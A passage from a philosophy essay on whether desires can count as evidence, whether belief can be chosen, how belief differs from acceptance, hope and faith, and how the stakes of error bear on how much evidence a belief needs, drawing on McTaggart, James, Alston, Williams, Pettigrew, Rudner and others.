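The last of these arguments appeals to modesty. When a doubter says that he sees no evidence of a good purpose in the universe, people tell him that the human intellect is feeble and that he should believe in the purpose anyway. McTaggart answered that this argument would prove the opposite conclusion equally well, since a feeble intellect could also have missed evidence that the universe is heading toward a bad end. No one can reply that there is less evidence for the bad end, because the same feeble intellect would have to weigh it. Modesty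 is a reason to suspend judgment. If I glance at a garden at twilight and see no lilies, I may be wrong, but concluding that there are exactly seventeen would be much rasher.

Russell made a related argument from symmetry in his review. He doubted that anyone could strictly prove that evil is incompatible with a good and powerful God, because evil may be necessary for some greater good. But good things may also exist only because they make worse evils possible. Anyone who uses our ignorance to defend the first possibility has to allow the second.

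In *Popular Science Monthly* in 1909, James in turn accused McTaggart and others of "vicious abstractionism", the habit of picking one feature out of a complicated situation and treating the whole as nothing but that feature. Applied here, the complaint would be that nobody believes in God merely because he wants to. A believer's wish is mixed up with arguments, experiences and a tradition that has helped people he admires.

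That fairly describes most believers. But if their other reasons are good, they are good without the wish, and believers can judge those reasons better by setting the wish aside. McTaggart was also answering people who did offer the wish as a separate reason, as Lewis later did.

### Ideals as guides

G. Lowes Dickinson, who read McTaggart's book in manuscript, had recommended this kind of sorting a year earlier. In *Religion*, Dickinson (1905) argued that we can know things, including any truths about God, only by experience and legitimate inference from it. When a man says that he senses God directly, Dickinson expected analysis to find several things in this impression, including what the man was taught as a child, what he has inferred from life, and what he profoundly wants to be true. The first two need checking, and the third should be left out unless someone can show that our desires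 help determine the truth.

Dickinson made the same point about sudden conversions. He had never heard of a Muslim or Hindu having a revelation of Christian truth without already knowing about Christianity. Converts seem to become certain of ideas they already had. Some Christians say that they first accepted their faith on authority but have since found that it helps them through trouble. Dickinson said this is evidence that the belief works, but not that it is true.

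Dickinson still wanted to keep something he called faith, an assumption made by the emotions and the will that life is somehow worth while in spite of appearances. A person who does not know whether there is a God, or whether humanity will progress, may choose the possibility she finds most valuable and build her life around it. She has to admit that she doesn't know, keep looking for the truth, and give up her faith as soon as knowledge contradicts it. A friend suggested calling this attitude hope, but Dickinson thought that word too weak. He blamed agnostics for saying "I will not consider" when they were entitled to say only "I do not know".

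Dickinson saw how easily his faith could turn into wishful thinking. His main safeguard is that faith must give way to knowledge, which works well for questions that someone may one day answer. Columbus, for example, sailed with a dream of Asia and found America. But we may never learn whether people survive death, and then knowledge would never replace the faith. The believer would have to keep her own confidence in check, with nothing outside her to correct it.

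### When is a desire evidence?

We can test all these arguments with the likelihood ratio. A desire is evidence for a claim only if we would be less likely to have the desire if the claim were false. Hunger easily passes this test. Animals evolved hunger because there was food and those that looked for it survived, so in a world without food there would be no hunger. This is why Lewis's examples are persuasive.

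We should expect most people to want immortality whether or not there is an afterlife, because animals that avoided death left more offspring than animals that didn't, and humans can foresee that they will die. Suppose the chance that people would have this desire is 0.9 if there is an afterlife and 0.8 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. If someone was 50 per cent confident in an afterlife, the desire should raise their confidence to about 53 per cent. If they were 10 per cent confident, it should raise it to about 11 per cent.

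Billions of people share the desire, but that makes little difference. Ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength would multiply the odds by about 3.2, but the desires of ten people who inherited the same fear of death from the same ancestors are not independent.

Lewis could object that he meant a different desire from the wish to avoid dying. In his autobiography, *Surprised by Joy* (1955), he describes a piercing longing that came over him as a child when he remembered a toy garden his brother had made in the lid of a biscuit tin. Nothing he later obtained satisfied it. Suppose the chance of such a longing is 0.9 if we were made for another world and only 0.3 if we were not. The ratio is then 3, so someone who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that we were made for another world should raise that to 25 per cent.

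So the argument from desire could have some force, depending on how well we can explain the longing without heaven. One rival explanation is that a restlessness no success can cure may have helped our ancestors, since animals that stayed contented would stop looking for food and mates. The 0.9 is also open to dispute, since not everyone reports the longing, and a creator might have had reasons to make contented creatures. Both figures are guesses, and a person who hopes for heaven can easily guess in its favour.

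### Experiments on wishful thinking

Psychologists have studied how strongly wishes affect what people expect. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that in American presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, voters who expected their own candidate to win outnumbered those who expected their candidate to lose by about four to one. But surveys alone cannot settle the question, because voters mostly talk to people who agree with them, and many may simply have misjudged what the rest of the country thought.

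In the classic laboratory test of wishful thinking, a person sees a small deck in which, for example, half the cards are marked. She is told that drawing a marked card will win or lose her something, and she predicts whether the next card will be marked. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experimental evidence in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) and found that people reliably predict the card they want in these games. The evidence for wishful thinking in other tasks was much weaker, particularly when people judged how probable something was. In 2010, after five more experiments, Windschitl and colleagues proposed that people often judge the probabilities realistically and let their wishes decide only when they have to guess.

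This resembles James's recommendation to choose by desire when the evidence is evenly balanced. It also shows that such a choice tells us little about the world. The player follows her wish even though it cannot contain any information about the next card.

Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay studied a case with more at stake in *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017). Before the 2016 American presidential election, they asked 900 people who they wanted to win and who they thought would win. They then gave them polling evidence that favoured one candidate and asked again who would win. Some participants wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to, so good polls for Trump matched their hopes but contradicted their expectations, which let the researchers separate the two influences. People changed their minds more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether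 or not the polls agreed with what they already believed.

The researchers could not randomly assign people to support a candidate, and Tappin later argued, with Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, that this makes such studies hard to interpret. Supporters of the two candidates may also have differed in how much they trusted polls. Jan Engelmann and colleagues avoided this problem in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), a set of experiments with more than 1,700 people. In some, participants judged which way a striped pattern tilted, knowing that one direction might bring an electric shock. They were worse at recognising patterns linked to a shock, especially when the patterns were harder to make out.

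If ambiguity makes wishful thinking worse, it should be especially strong about God and the afterlife, where the evidence is extremely ambiguous and nobody can check the answers. But the experiments don't test such beliefs directly, and findings about how people judge a tilted pattern may not apply to beliefs about heaven.

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger offer a kinder explanation of wishful thinking in *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking Are Compatible* (2024). They argue that when people adopt a goal, they develop feelings that favour the conclusion they are aiming at, and then treat these feelings as evidence in the way Bayes' rule requires. If this is right, wishful thinkers may be reasoning correctly from misleading evidence. But someone who learns that her goal would have produced the same feeling whether or not the conclusion was true should give that feeling a likelihood ratio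 of 1 and stop relying on it.

### Feelings as evidence about value

Feelings may be much better evidence about what is good or bad than about what exists. The widow's grief seems to show that her husband mattered and that his death was a loss, though it may not show that he is alive. A person who watched a child being tortured and felt nothing would be missing something that a list of the physical facts would not supply. McTaggart similarly said that we should be humble in judging reality and "imperious in judging of goodness".

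Some philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. Christine Tappolet, for example, argues that to feel fear is to experience something as fearsome, much as to see a tomato is to experience it as red. Michael Brady finds the comparison misleading. When we see a tomato we don't normally look for further reasons to think it is there, but when we feel afraid in a dark street we look around for signs of danger. He concludes that emotions mainly draw our attention to questions of value, which we have to answer in other ways. McTaggart's example of the Viking supports Brady's view, since the Viking's feelings about a peaceful heaven were as strong as anyone's.

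The test for desires also raises a problem for moral feelings. Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has shaped these feelings. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, and would have done so whatever the moral truth was. If moral truths are independent of human attitudes, the likelihood ratio for moral feelings may be close to 1 as well. Street concluded instead that values depend on the attitudes of those who value things. In that case feelings are good evidence about value, but this is evidence about ourselves and not about a moral order in the universe.

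Theists sometimes also argue that our feelings reveal real moral truths, and that a good creator best explains why such truths exist. Both claims are controversial among philosophers, including some who believe in God.

People can also judge how valuable a belief is without holding it. Russell thought McTaggart underestimated what people lose when they stop loving God, because no human being is unchanging, sinless and always strong enough to help. But he agreed with McTaggart that this loss is no reason to think God exists. McTaggart held that religion requires at least the claim that the universe is good on the whole. Someone's feelings can help her decide how much a child's death from cancer should count against that claim, but she can't learn from them how many children die of cancer or whether any of them live again.

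## Can we believe by choice, and how does that differ from believing tentatively?

James would permit the widow to believe that her husband is in heaven, but his permission doesn't help her if she can't believe it. Suppose she thinks the evidence leaves the question open and she wants the comfort. Can she believe it just by deciding to?

Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can choose at least some of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) explains the kinds of control that the philosopher William Alston distinguished. We have direct control over anything we can do just by deciding to, such as picturing a pine tree. Opening a door is almost as immediate, but it also depends on the door working. Getting fit enough to run a marathon takes months of effort. We also influence some things without aiming to, as when someone spends more time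 with relatives of a different political party and her own opinions gradually change.

Hardly anyone doubts that we have some indirect control over our beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* gives the example of a person who walks into a dark room believing that the light is off, flips the switch, and then believes that it is on. This works because she can change the fact. The widow can't change whether there is a heaven, but she could follow Blaise Pascal's advice to people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't. He told them to go to mass and take holy water, which might or might not lead to belief. John Locke argued for religious toleration partly because we lack direct control over our beliefs, so a magistrate who punishes people for them is demanding something they cannot do by trying.

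### Why most philosophers think we cannot believe at will

Alston asked his readers to start believing immediately that the United States is still a British colony, imagining, if they needed a motive, an offer of $500 million. He was sure he couldn't do it and doubted anyone could. The example shows only that we can't choose to believe something obviously false. Alston thought that when a claim is neither clearly true nor clearly false, people who say they chose to believe it either had no real choice or are only using it as a basis for action.

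Alston was describing human psychology, which could have been different. David Hume took a similar view. According to *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, Hume's account suggests that beliefs, like hiccups, just happen not to respond to the will.

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody could possibly believe at will. We can't blush at will either, but we can imagine people who could. Williams thought belief was different because beliefs aim at truth, and to believe something is to take it to be true. Suppose I could make myself believe that it was raining, whether or not it was. Afterward I would have to regard this belief as my view of the weather while knowing that I had acquired it without regard to the weather. Williams thought nobody could do this in full consciousness. Whenever I succeeded in believing something at will,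 I would have to think that I hadn't, so I could hardly know that I had the ability.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied by inventing a community called Credam, whose members can occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they already have some evidence. As soon as a Credamite succeeds, he forgets having done so. For example, a seriously ill Credamite might know that patients who expect to recover do better. She wills herself to expect recovery, forgets that she did, and from then on thinks she is simply judging her chances. Credamites know they have this power, but none can identify a belief that came from it. If someone proves to a Credamite that he willed a particular belief, he either rejects the proof or loses the belief.

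Williams also assumed that anyone who could believe at will could do so regardless of the truth. But *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of course notes on his argument, points out that some voluntarists would deny this. They claim only that we can choose what to believe when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Williams's argument therefore fails as a proof, but Barbara Winters drew a more modest conclusion from it. She held that nobody can think both that she believes something and that her belief arose and continues in a way unconnected with its truth. That seems right, and it is a difficulty for the widow. If she fully understood that she believed in heaven only because she needed comfort, and that she would have believed in it even if it didn't exist, she would find the belief hard to keep.

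Hieronymi's *Controlling Attitudes* (2004) explains the difficulty differently. Suppose my life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and I am a terrible liar. I have an excellent reason to want to believe that he is innocent. But this reason convinces me only that it would be *good* to believe him innocent, which is a belief about my own state of mind. To believe that he is innocent, I have to answer a question about the butler, and the danger to my life has no bearing on it.

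Hieronymi also rejects the common explanation of why taking a pill to produce a belief doesn't count as believing at will, which is only that the method is indirect. Cooking dinner takes many steps too, and it is voluntary. On her view, a person who takes the pill acts voluntarily but manages her beliefs from outside, as she might make herself blush by doing something embarrassing.

Nishi Shah's point about deliberation, known as "transparency", is that the question whether to believe a claim p is settled "by, and only by, resolving whether p is true". In *Doxastic deliberation*, Shah and Velleman explain this by saying that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Imagining has no such standard, so someone who merely imagines that the butler is innocent makes no mistake if he is guilty. In *The transparent failure of norms*, Sullivan-Bissett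 and Noordhof (2019) doubt that such a standard can explain transparency. Even if they are right, transparency could still be a fact about how we deliberate. It applies only while a person is consciously considering what to believe, so wishes can still influence beliefs she never examines.

### When the evidence leaves room

Voluntarists usually give examples in which the evidence is unclear. Carl Ginet describes a driver who is 50 miles into a trip, cannot quite remember locking her front door, and decides to believe she did. Blake Roeber imagines someone walking toward a road sign. From far away the sign is a blur, so she should have no belief about what it says, but from two feet away she should believe it says "Exit 15". Somewhere in between, the evidence supports believing and withholding belief equally well, and Roeber thinks she can then choose either.

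But the person in these examples may not be changing how confident she is. Ginet's driver may be 85 per cent confident that the door is locked both before and after her decision. If so, she has decided to stop worrying and keep driving. Roeber's walker may likewise be choosing whether to call her state of mind a belief. Most of the literature treats belief as something a person either has or lacks, and the encyclopedia calls the question of whether we can choose our credences "underexplored".

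Sharon Ryan answers Alston's $500 million challenge with the example of a driver who sees a mother and child walking beside the road. The driver couldn't bring herself to run them over for a million dollars, but she freely drives past them. So being unable to do something for money doesn't show that we lack control over it. But Ryan's driver can't do it because she finds it horrifying, whereas Alston's reader may have no objection to believing that the United States is a colony, may badly want the money, and still be unable to believe it.

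Andrew Reisner found a case in which choosing a belief looks entirely rational. Alice sits in front of a screen connected to a machine that perfectly reads her mind. The screen will show a number that depends on the number she expects to see. If she expects zero or more, the machine halves her number and adds 1. If she expects a negative number, it halves it and subtracts 1. So if Alice expects 10, the screen will show 6, and once she realises this she can't go on expecting 10. The screen will match her expectation only if she expects 2 or −2, and she can settle on either. Reisner calls the switch from one to the other a "leap of knowledge". Like James's climber, Alice can choose because her belief affects the outcome, whereas the widow's belief about heaven has no effect on whether it is true.

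Elizabeth Jackson argues that for most people the evidence about religion permits more than one rational attitude, and that many of them can therefore directly choose to believe. If it does, a person who picks one of those attitudes isn't believing more than the evidence allows. Her argument therefore doesn't help someone who wants to be certain that God exists when the evidence permits only modest confidence.

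*Choosing and Refusing* reports seven experiments in which Turri, Rose and Buckwalter asked non-philosophers to read short stories and rate how far they agreed that the characters could choose what to believe. Participants mostly agreed, which the researchers took as strong evidence that voluntary belief is conceptually possible and as some evidence that people are capable of it. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt replied with new studies in *Are We Pre-Theoretically Committed to Doxastic Voluntarism?* (2022). Their participants also tended to say that a character had "chosen" a belief when he had clearly acquired it by indirect means. So when people say that someone chose a belief, they may mean only that he chose to do something that led to it, such as reading certain books.

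Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin found in 2020 that people attribute more control over beliefs to others than to themselves. People know their own evidence much better than anyone else's, so their judgments about themselves are probably more reliable. Researchers could test control over belief more directly by paying people to change a belief and then seeing how they bet.

Setting standards for beliefs can make sense even if we can't choose them and have no duty to do the impossible, because we can influence what we believe. Clifford's shipowner could have had his ship inspected, and he could have thought about his doubts instead of stifling them. Rik Peels holds that this kind of influence makes people responsible for their beliefs. In *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, Salmieri and Bayer (2013) say that Alston wrongly assumed that choosing a belief must mean choosing to assent to a particular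 claim. Richard Feldman compares the duties of a believer to those that come with a role, which people can have even when they are unable to fulfil them, but we can blame the shipowner without going that far.

### Telling a tentative belief from an adopted one

A person believes something tentatively when she has limited confidence in it and is ready to revise it. She adopts a belief when she decides to hold it for a reason other than evidence that it is true. Two detectives might each say, "I can't be certain, but I believe the butler did it," and both might be right. One is 70 per cent confident because of the evidence he has found, while the other has talked himself into the same confidence because his chief wants the case closed.

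Counter-evidence can help tell them apart. Suppose the fingerprints on the poison bottle turn out to be the cook's. The detective who tentatively believes the butler did it becomes less confident, while the one who chose to believe it starts looking for reasons why the butler might have worn gloves. This test isn't perfect, because people can be stubborn about beliefs they originally formed from evidence, and even a chosen belief may collapse if the butler proves he was abroad.

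Removing the benefit can also show whether a belief depended on it. If the chief retires and everyone stops caring whether the case is closed, the first detective has no reason to change his mind. If the second detective then becomes less confident, his belief depended on pleasing the chief.

We can use a bet to test whether either detective is as confident as he says. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the butler did it. Someone who is 70 per cent confident should be willing to pay up to about £70 for it, if he cares only about the money. If the second detective will pay only £20, he never adopted the belief and was going along with his chief. If he will pay £70, we still need to look at how he responds to evidence and to the loss of the benefit to find out why he is so confident.

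These tests work badly for untestable claims. No one can settle a bet about heaven, so the widow can only imagine what she would stake, and she can imagine a large sum without risking anything. She may also never encounter direct counter-evidence. But she can still watch how she responds to weaker evidence. Suppose a medium passes on a message from her husband, and she becomes more confident that he is in heaven. Later a newspaper shows that the medium was a fraud. If her confidence doesn't then fall, something other than evidence is sustaining it.

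### Acting on a claim without believing it

People can also commit to a claim without being confident that it is true. Suppose a biologist thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a common virus causes a form of dementia, but spends five years investigating the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the ethics of belief recounts that Descartes advised Princess Elisabeth to embrace the opinions that seem most probable, so that she would not be indecisive when it was time to act. The biologist may be acting sensibly even though she is acting on an improbable hypothesis.

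Suppose a researcher thinks a hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Her work on it would be worth 30 points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a safer project would be worth 2 points. Working on the hypothesis has an expected value of 10 per cent of 30, or 3 points, so she should choose it even though she thinks it will probably fail. She doesn't need to be more than 10 per cent confident in the hypothesis to make this choice and, strictly speaking, she tentatively believes it is false.

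*An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), by the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, describes belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer may accept for professional purposes that her client is innocent, whatever she feels. People can choose to accept a claim, but not to feel that it is true.

In a paper from the same year, the American philosopher Michael Bratman stressed that people can accept a claim in one context and not in another. In his example, a man is planning building work, and his contractors can give him only a range of possible costs. To be safe, he assumes in his budget that the total will be at the top of the range. But if someone offers him a bet on the actual total, he drops that assumption and makes his best guess. Similarly, when the biologist designs an experiment, she may assume that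 the virus causes dementia, but not when a patient asks her for advice.

Bas van Fraassen used "acceptance" in a stronger sense in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his view, a physicist who accepts a theory about electrons commits herself to working with it and believes that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it says about observable things is true. This is a bold belief, since it covers observations nobody has made yet. But she doesn't have to believe what the theory says about things nobody can observe, including that electrons exist.

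A working hypothesis is a claim that someone accepts in order to test it. James's chemist had one, and he gave it up after a year of inconclusive results. Suppose the biologist runs a pilot study that would succeed 80 per cent of the time if her hypothesis is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. A failure would then be four times as likely if the hypothesis is false, and it would lower the probability that she is right from 10 per cent to a little under 3 per cent. Her project would be worth only about 0.8 points, so she should switch to the safer one. If she had adopted the belief to keep up her spirits, she might explain the failure away and carry on.

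Hope requires even less confidence than a working hypothesis usually does. John Stuart Mill discussed it in "Theism", an essay published in 1874, the year after his death. He thought there was some evidence for a creator of limited power, but nothing that justified belief in a life after death. He proposed to move the supernatural "from the region of Belief into that of simple Hope". Mill observed that a cheerful person dwells on the bright side of life without misjudging the dark side, and that we don't need to brood on death all day to remember that we will die. Likewise, someone can let her imagination dwell on an afterlife while admitting that she has no evidence for it. Mill was recommending that we choose what to think about, which we control much better than what we believe. A person who often pictures heaven may come to think it more likely, so she has to keep checking that her confidence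 hasn't grown.

The American philosopher Lara Buchak thinks faith requires more than hope. In "Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?" (2012), she describes a person with faith in a claim as willing to take a risk on it without first looking for more evidence. A husband who hires a detective to follow his wife doesn't have faith in her, even if he stays with her in the meantime. This kind of faith doesn't require certainty, and a person can keep it while her confidence in the claim goes up and down. It resembles the faith that Dickinson recommended, except that he wanted believers to keep looking for the truth.

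It can be rational to turn down evidence when gathering it takes too much time. If the pilot study took no time, the biologist would do better to run it before committing herself. It has a 26 per cent chance of success, after which her project would be worth about 9.2 points, and a 74 per cent chance of failure, after which she could take the safer project for 2 points. On average, that gives her about 3.9 points instead of 3. But if she would lose more than 0.9 points by spending time on the pilot, she should skip it.

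Buchak argues that people who especially dislike risk can be rational to refuse even free evidence, because it might mislead them into giving up something good. Her argument works best when a person is already quite confident and further evidence is unlikely to be decisive. A biologist who disliked risk that much would probably not have staked five years on a 10 per cent chance. A better reason for the biologist to stay committed is that a project will never make progress if she reconsiders it after every bad week.

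| Attitude | What supports it | Does it change with the evidence? | Does it imply confidence? | The biologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative belief | Evidence that the claim is true | Yes | Yes, but limited | She gives the hypothesis 10 per cent, so she tentatively believes that it is false |
| Adopted belief | A benefit of believing | Often not, unless the evidence is overwhelming | Yes, possibly more than the evidence warrants | She persuades herself that the hypothesis is true because this keeps her working |
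| Acceptance | The claim is useful as a premise | Only if the evidence makes it less useful | No, though van Fraassen requires belief that a theory fits all observations | She assumes it when designing experiments, but not when advising patients |
| Working hypothesis | The claim is worth testing | Yes, because she drops it if the tests go badly | No, only that it has some chance of being true | She will switch projects if the pilot study fails |
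| Hope | The claim would be good if true, and it might be | It can survive anything short of disproof | No, only that the claim is possible | She imagines a vaccine but still says 10 per cent |
| Faith as commitment | Acting on the claim is worth the risk without more evidence | Her credence does, but her commitment can outlast bad news | Some, enough to justify the risk | She commits five years and doesn't reconsider after each failed experiment |

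### Are acceptance and hope enough for religion?

These attitudes could give James much of what he wanted. A doubter who thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that God exists can still go to church, pray, hope that someone is listening, and accept God's existence as a premise when deciding how to live. None of this requires her to believe more than the evidence supports, so Clifford would have much less to object to. Some Christian and Muslim philosophers say that faith in God doesn't require belief that God exists. In other traditions the question matters less. Gavin Flood writes that in Hinduism a person's actions matter more than their beliefs, and David Benatar thinks an atheist can sensibly practise Judaism.

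But some goods seem to require belief itself. If a friend is charged with theft, it will hardly comfort her to hear that I accept her innocence for the purposes of our friendship, because she wants me to think she didn't do it. Finlay Malcolm and Michael Scott argue that religious faith in a claim does require believing it, and many churches and mosques would agree. It is hard to thank God wholeheartedly for a recovery while thinking that God probably doesn't exist. The widow can hope to see her husband again, but hope may not help her sleep the way belief would.

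The example of the friend supports adopted belief less than it seems to. She wants me to believe in her innocence on the evidence of the honesty I have seen in her over twenty years. If I had come to believe it by taking a pill, or because I would be lonely without her, she would have some reason to feel insulted. She values a belief that responds to what she is like. A religious believer may feel the same about God and want to trust him because he is trustworthy rather than because trust is pleasant.

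The widow's comfort is different, because it doesn't depend on how she came to believe. If only belief will comfort her, she may have good reason to go to mass, avoid sceptical books and wait for belief to come. But if Winters is right, the belief will be stable only if she forgets why she took it up, or finds something that looks to her like evidence. She would then be like a Credamite, unable to tell how much of her confidence came from what she had learned and how much from her need for comfort. If a neighbour asked how likely she thought it was that the dead live again, she would sincerely give him the wrong answer.

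## How much evidence is enough, and may the stakes decide?

The neighbour could also simply ask the widow whether she believes in heaven. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that it exists and hasn't let her need for comfort affect that figure. Whether 70 per cent is enough for a plain yes depends on how much she minds being wrong.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, puts numbers on James's two aims of believing truths and avoiding errors, using a method he credits to the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. A true belief is worth R, a false belief costs W, and suspending judgment is worth 0. If a person's credence in a claim is c, the expected value of believing it is

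c × R − (1 − c) × W

This is greater than 0, so that believing beats suspending judgment, when

c > W / (R + W)

If an error is as bad as a truth is good, W equals R and the threshold is 0.5. If an error is three times as bad, the threshold is 3R divided by 4R, or 0.75. With a credence of 0.7, the widow should believe in heaven in the first case and suspend judgment in the second. Her attitude to error determines whether she should believe, but she is 70 per cent confident in both cases and should accept the same bets.

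The threshold for belief never falls below 50 per cent, however little she minds being wrong, because she could also disbelieve in heaven, and being right about that would be worth R too. If her credence is only 20 per cent, the expected value of disbelieving is 0.8R − 0.2W and that of believing is 0.2R − 0.8W, which is always lower. On this model, if she is willing to risk error, she might be allowed to believe in heaven with a credence of 55 per cent, but not with one of 20 per cent.

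James could object that a true belief in heaven is worth more to her than a true belief that there is none. If the difference were large enough, believing would have the higher expected value even at a probability of 20 per cent. But then she would believe in heaven because she prefers that answer, and she would have to say, "I believe there is a heaven, and there probably isn't."

### Can the same evidence support different answers?

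Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, argued in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) that the same evidence never makes two opposite conclusions rational. Suppose a juror knows that the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Instead of weighing it, she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. If both beliefs are rational, White thought, weighing the evidence gives her no better chance of being right than the pill does. That seems absurd, since the point of weighing evidence is to find out what happened.

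White later debated Thomas Kelly of Princeton. In *Online Papers*, Kelly describes his side as an argument against the "Uniqueness Thesis", the view that for any body of evidence, there is exactly one rational attitude to a claim. People who reject this view are called permissivists.

The threshold formula supports a mild form of permissivism. In Pettigrew's example, an urn holds seven purple balls and three green ones, and someone is about to draw one at random. Everyone should be 70 per cent confident that the ball will be purple. A person with a threshold of 0.6 will believe that it will be purple, while a person with a threshold of 0.75 will suspend judgment, and both can be rational. White's pill example doesn't undermine this view, because the two people agree about the odds and neither believes that the ball will be green.

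Kelly suggested that the same reasoning could justify different credences. Horowitz disagrees in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*. She describes a case like his, in which two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and is 70 per cent confident that the Democrat will win. The other cares more about avoiding errors and is 60 per cent confident. She argues that their goals don't justify different credences in the way that tastes justify different orders in a diner, where a customer who likes salty snacks is right to order fries and one who likes sweet snacks is right to order ice cream.

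Her reason comes from how philosophers measure accuracy. One common measure squares the distance between a credence and the truth, so a credence of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. If the evidence makes the Democrat 70 per cent likely to win, a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a credence of 0.6 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.9. Other accepted measures penalise large errors more or less severely, but they all make 0.7 the best choice. Measures that don't can lead to very unreasonable credences. If the penalty were simply the distance from the truth, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for a credence of 0.7 but only 0.3 for complete certainty, so everyone should be certain of anything more likely than not.

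Horowitz seems right about this. Someone who hates being wrong has a reason to wait before saying she believes the Democrat will win, but no reason to lower her credence from 70 per cent to 60.

Permissivists also appeal to cases where the evidence is mixed. Pettigrew wrote his introduction two days after the 2020 American presidential election, when he and his friends were watching the same counts. Some were nearly certain that Joe Biden would win, and others were much less confident. The evidence pointed in several directions, and there may be no single correct way to combine it. It is hard to believe that the evidence supported exactly 83 per cent confidence and that 84 was irrational. But White could say that such evidence supports only a rough range, which is far from permitting opposite conclusions.

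### Can attitudes to risk shape priors?

Pettigrew accepts Horowitz's argument but thinks attitudes to error can still affect credences, because they can affect the priors people start from. People choosing a prior have no probabilities to calculate with yet, so Pettigrew proposes that they rank the possible outcomes of their choice from most to least accurate and decide how much weight to give each.

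Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election (Joe, Donald and Jo) and almost nothing else. If he is cautious and gives the most weight to the worst outcome, he should be one-third confident in each, so that he does equally well whoever wins. If he is bold and gives a weight of 1/2 to the best outcome, 1/3 to the middle one and 1/6 to the worst, his credences in the three candidates should be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Pettigrew regards both attitudes as rational.

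The weights don't determine which candidate gets the 1/2. Pettigrew permits all six arrangements, so a bold boy who likes Jo may start out 50 per cent confident that she will win. This lets desire influence his confidence in a way that the threshold formula does not. The effect is small if strong evidence arrives later. If the boy sees results that are 100 times as likely if Jo is winning, his confidence rises to 99 per cent, while someone who started at 1/6, or 17 per cent, reaches 95. But if no evidence bore on the question, the two would stay at 50 and 17 per cent.

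In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, a review of Pettigrew's book, Babic (2025) points out that for any prior, even a high one in a wild conspiracy theory, there is some attitude to risk that permits it. Pettigrew suspects that some attitudes are too extreme to be rational, but admits he can't say where the line is. He imagines a woman who, because of such a prior, is confident that a vaccine is harmful and wants to destroy the supply. He thinks her credence may be rational but that she would be wrong to act on it, because she would impose on others a risk that hardly any of them would take. He compares her to a mountaineer who leads a cautious friend up a dangerous route.

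This explains what is wrong with destroying vaccines, and perhaps with burning heretics, as Torquemada did. It leaves open whether Torquemada's certainty was itself a mistake, and Babic wishes Pettigrew had said more about that. Babic also objects that a rule for choosing priors is useless if people can't choose what to believe.

Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, raises worries of his own. He prefers a view on which, once a person has settled how averse he is to error, ideally only one prior is left for him. That would at least prevent the boy from favouring the candidate he likes. It is hard to see why a willingness to risk error should entitle anyone to 50 per cent confidence in Jo in particular.

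### Rudner's argument from the costs of error

Scientists also have to decide how much evidence is enough. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they cannot do this without making moral judgments. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) contrasts the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand much stronger evidence for the first because a mistake could kill people. Since no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought that how strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

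The formula gives the same result. If wrongly accepting the drug as safe would do 999 times as much harm as rightly accepting it would do good, scientists should be 99.9 per cent confident before they accept it. If the ratio for the buckles is three to one, 75 per cent confidence is enough. Magnus notes that James had already made this argument, although he did not apply it to science.

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for a veterinarian to use on animals but not for a doctor to use on children. A single verdict of safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of them, but both can use a report that the batch has a 98 per cent chance of being safe.

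Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, so the same problem arises. This is unconvincing, because a scientist can be 98 per cent confident that a vaccine is safe without also deciding to accept a claim about that confidence.

Heather Douglas gave a better reply in 2000, which is that scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report. She described slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of cancers, because some of the slides were ambiguous. A pathologist would exaggerate the danger by calling every doubtful growth a cancer and understate it by ignoring them all. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics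 of Rudner's original argument but thinks Rudner's conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. For example, the United Nations climate panel calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66 per cent. A scientist whose own estimate is somewhere between 60 and 75 per cent has to decide whether to use the word.

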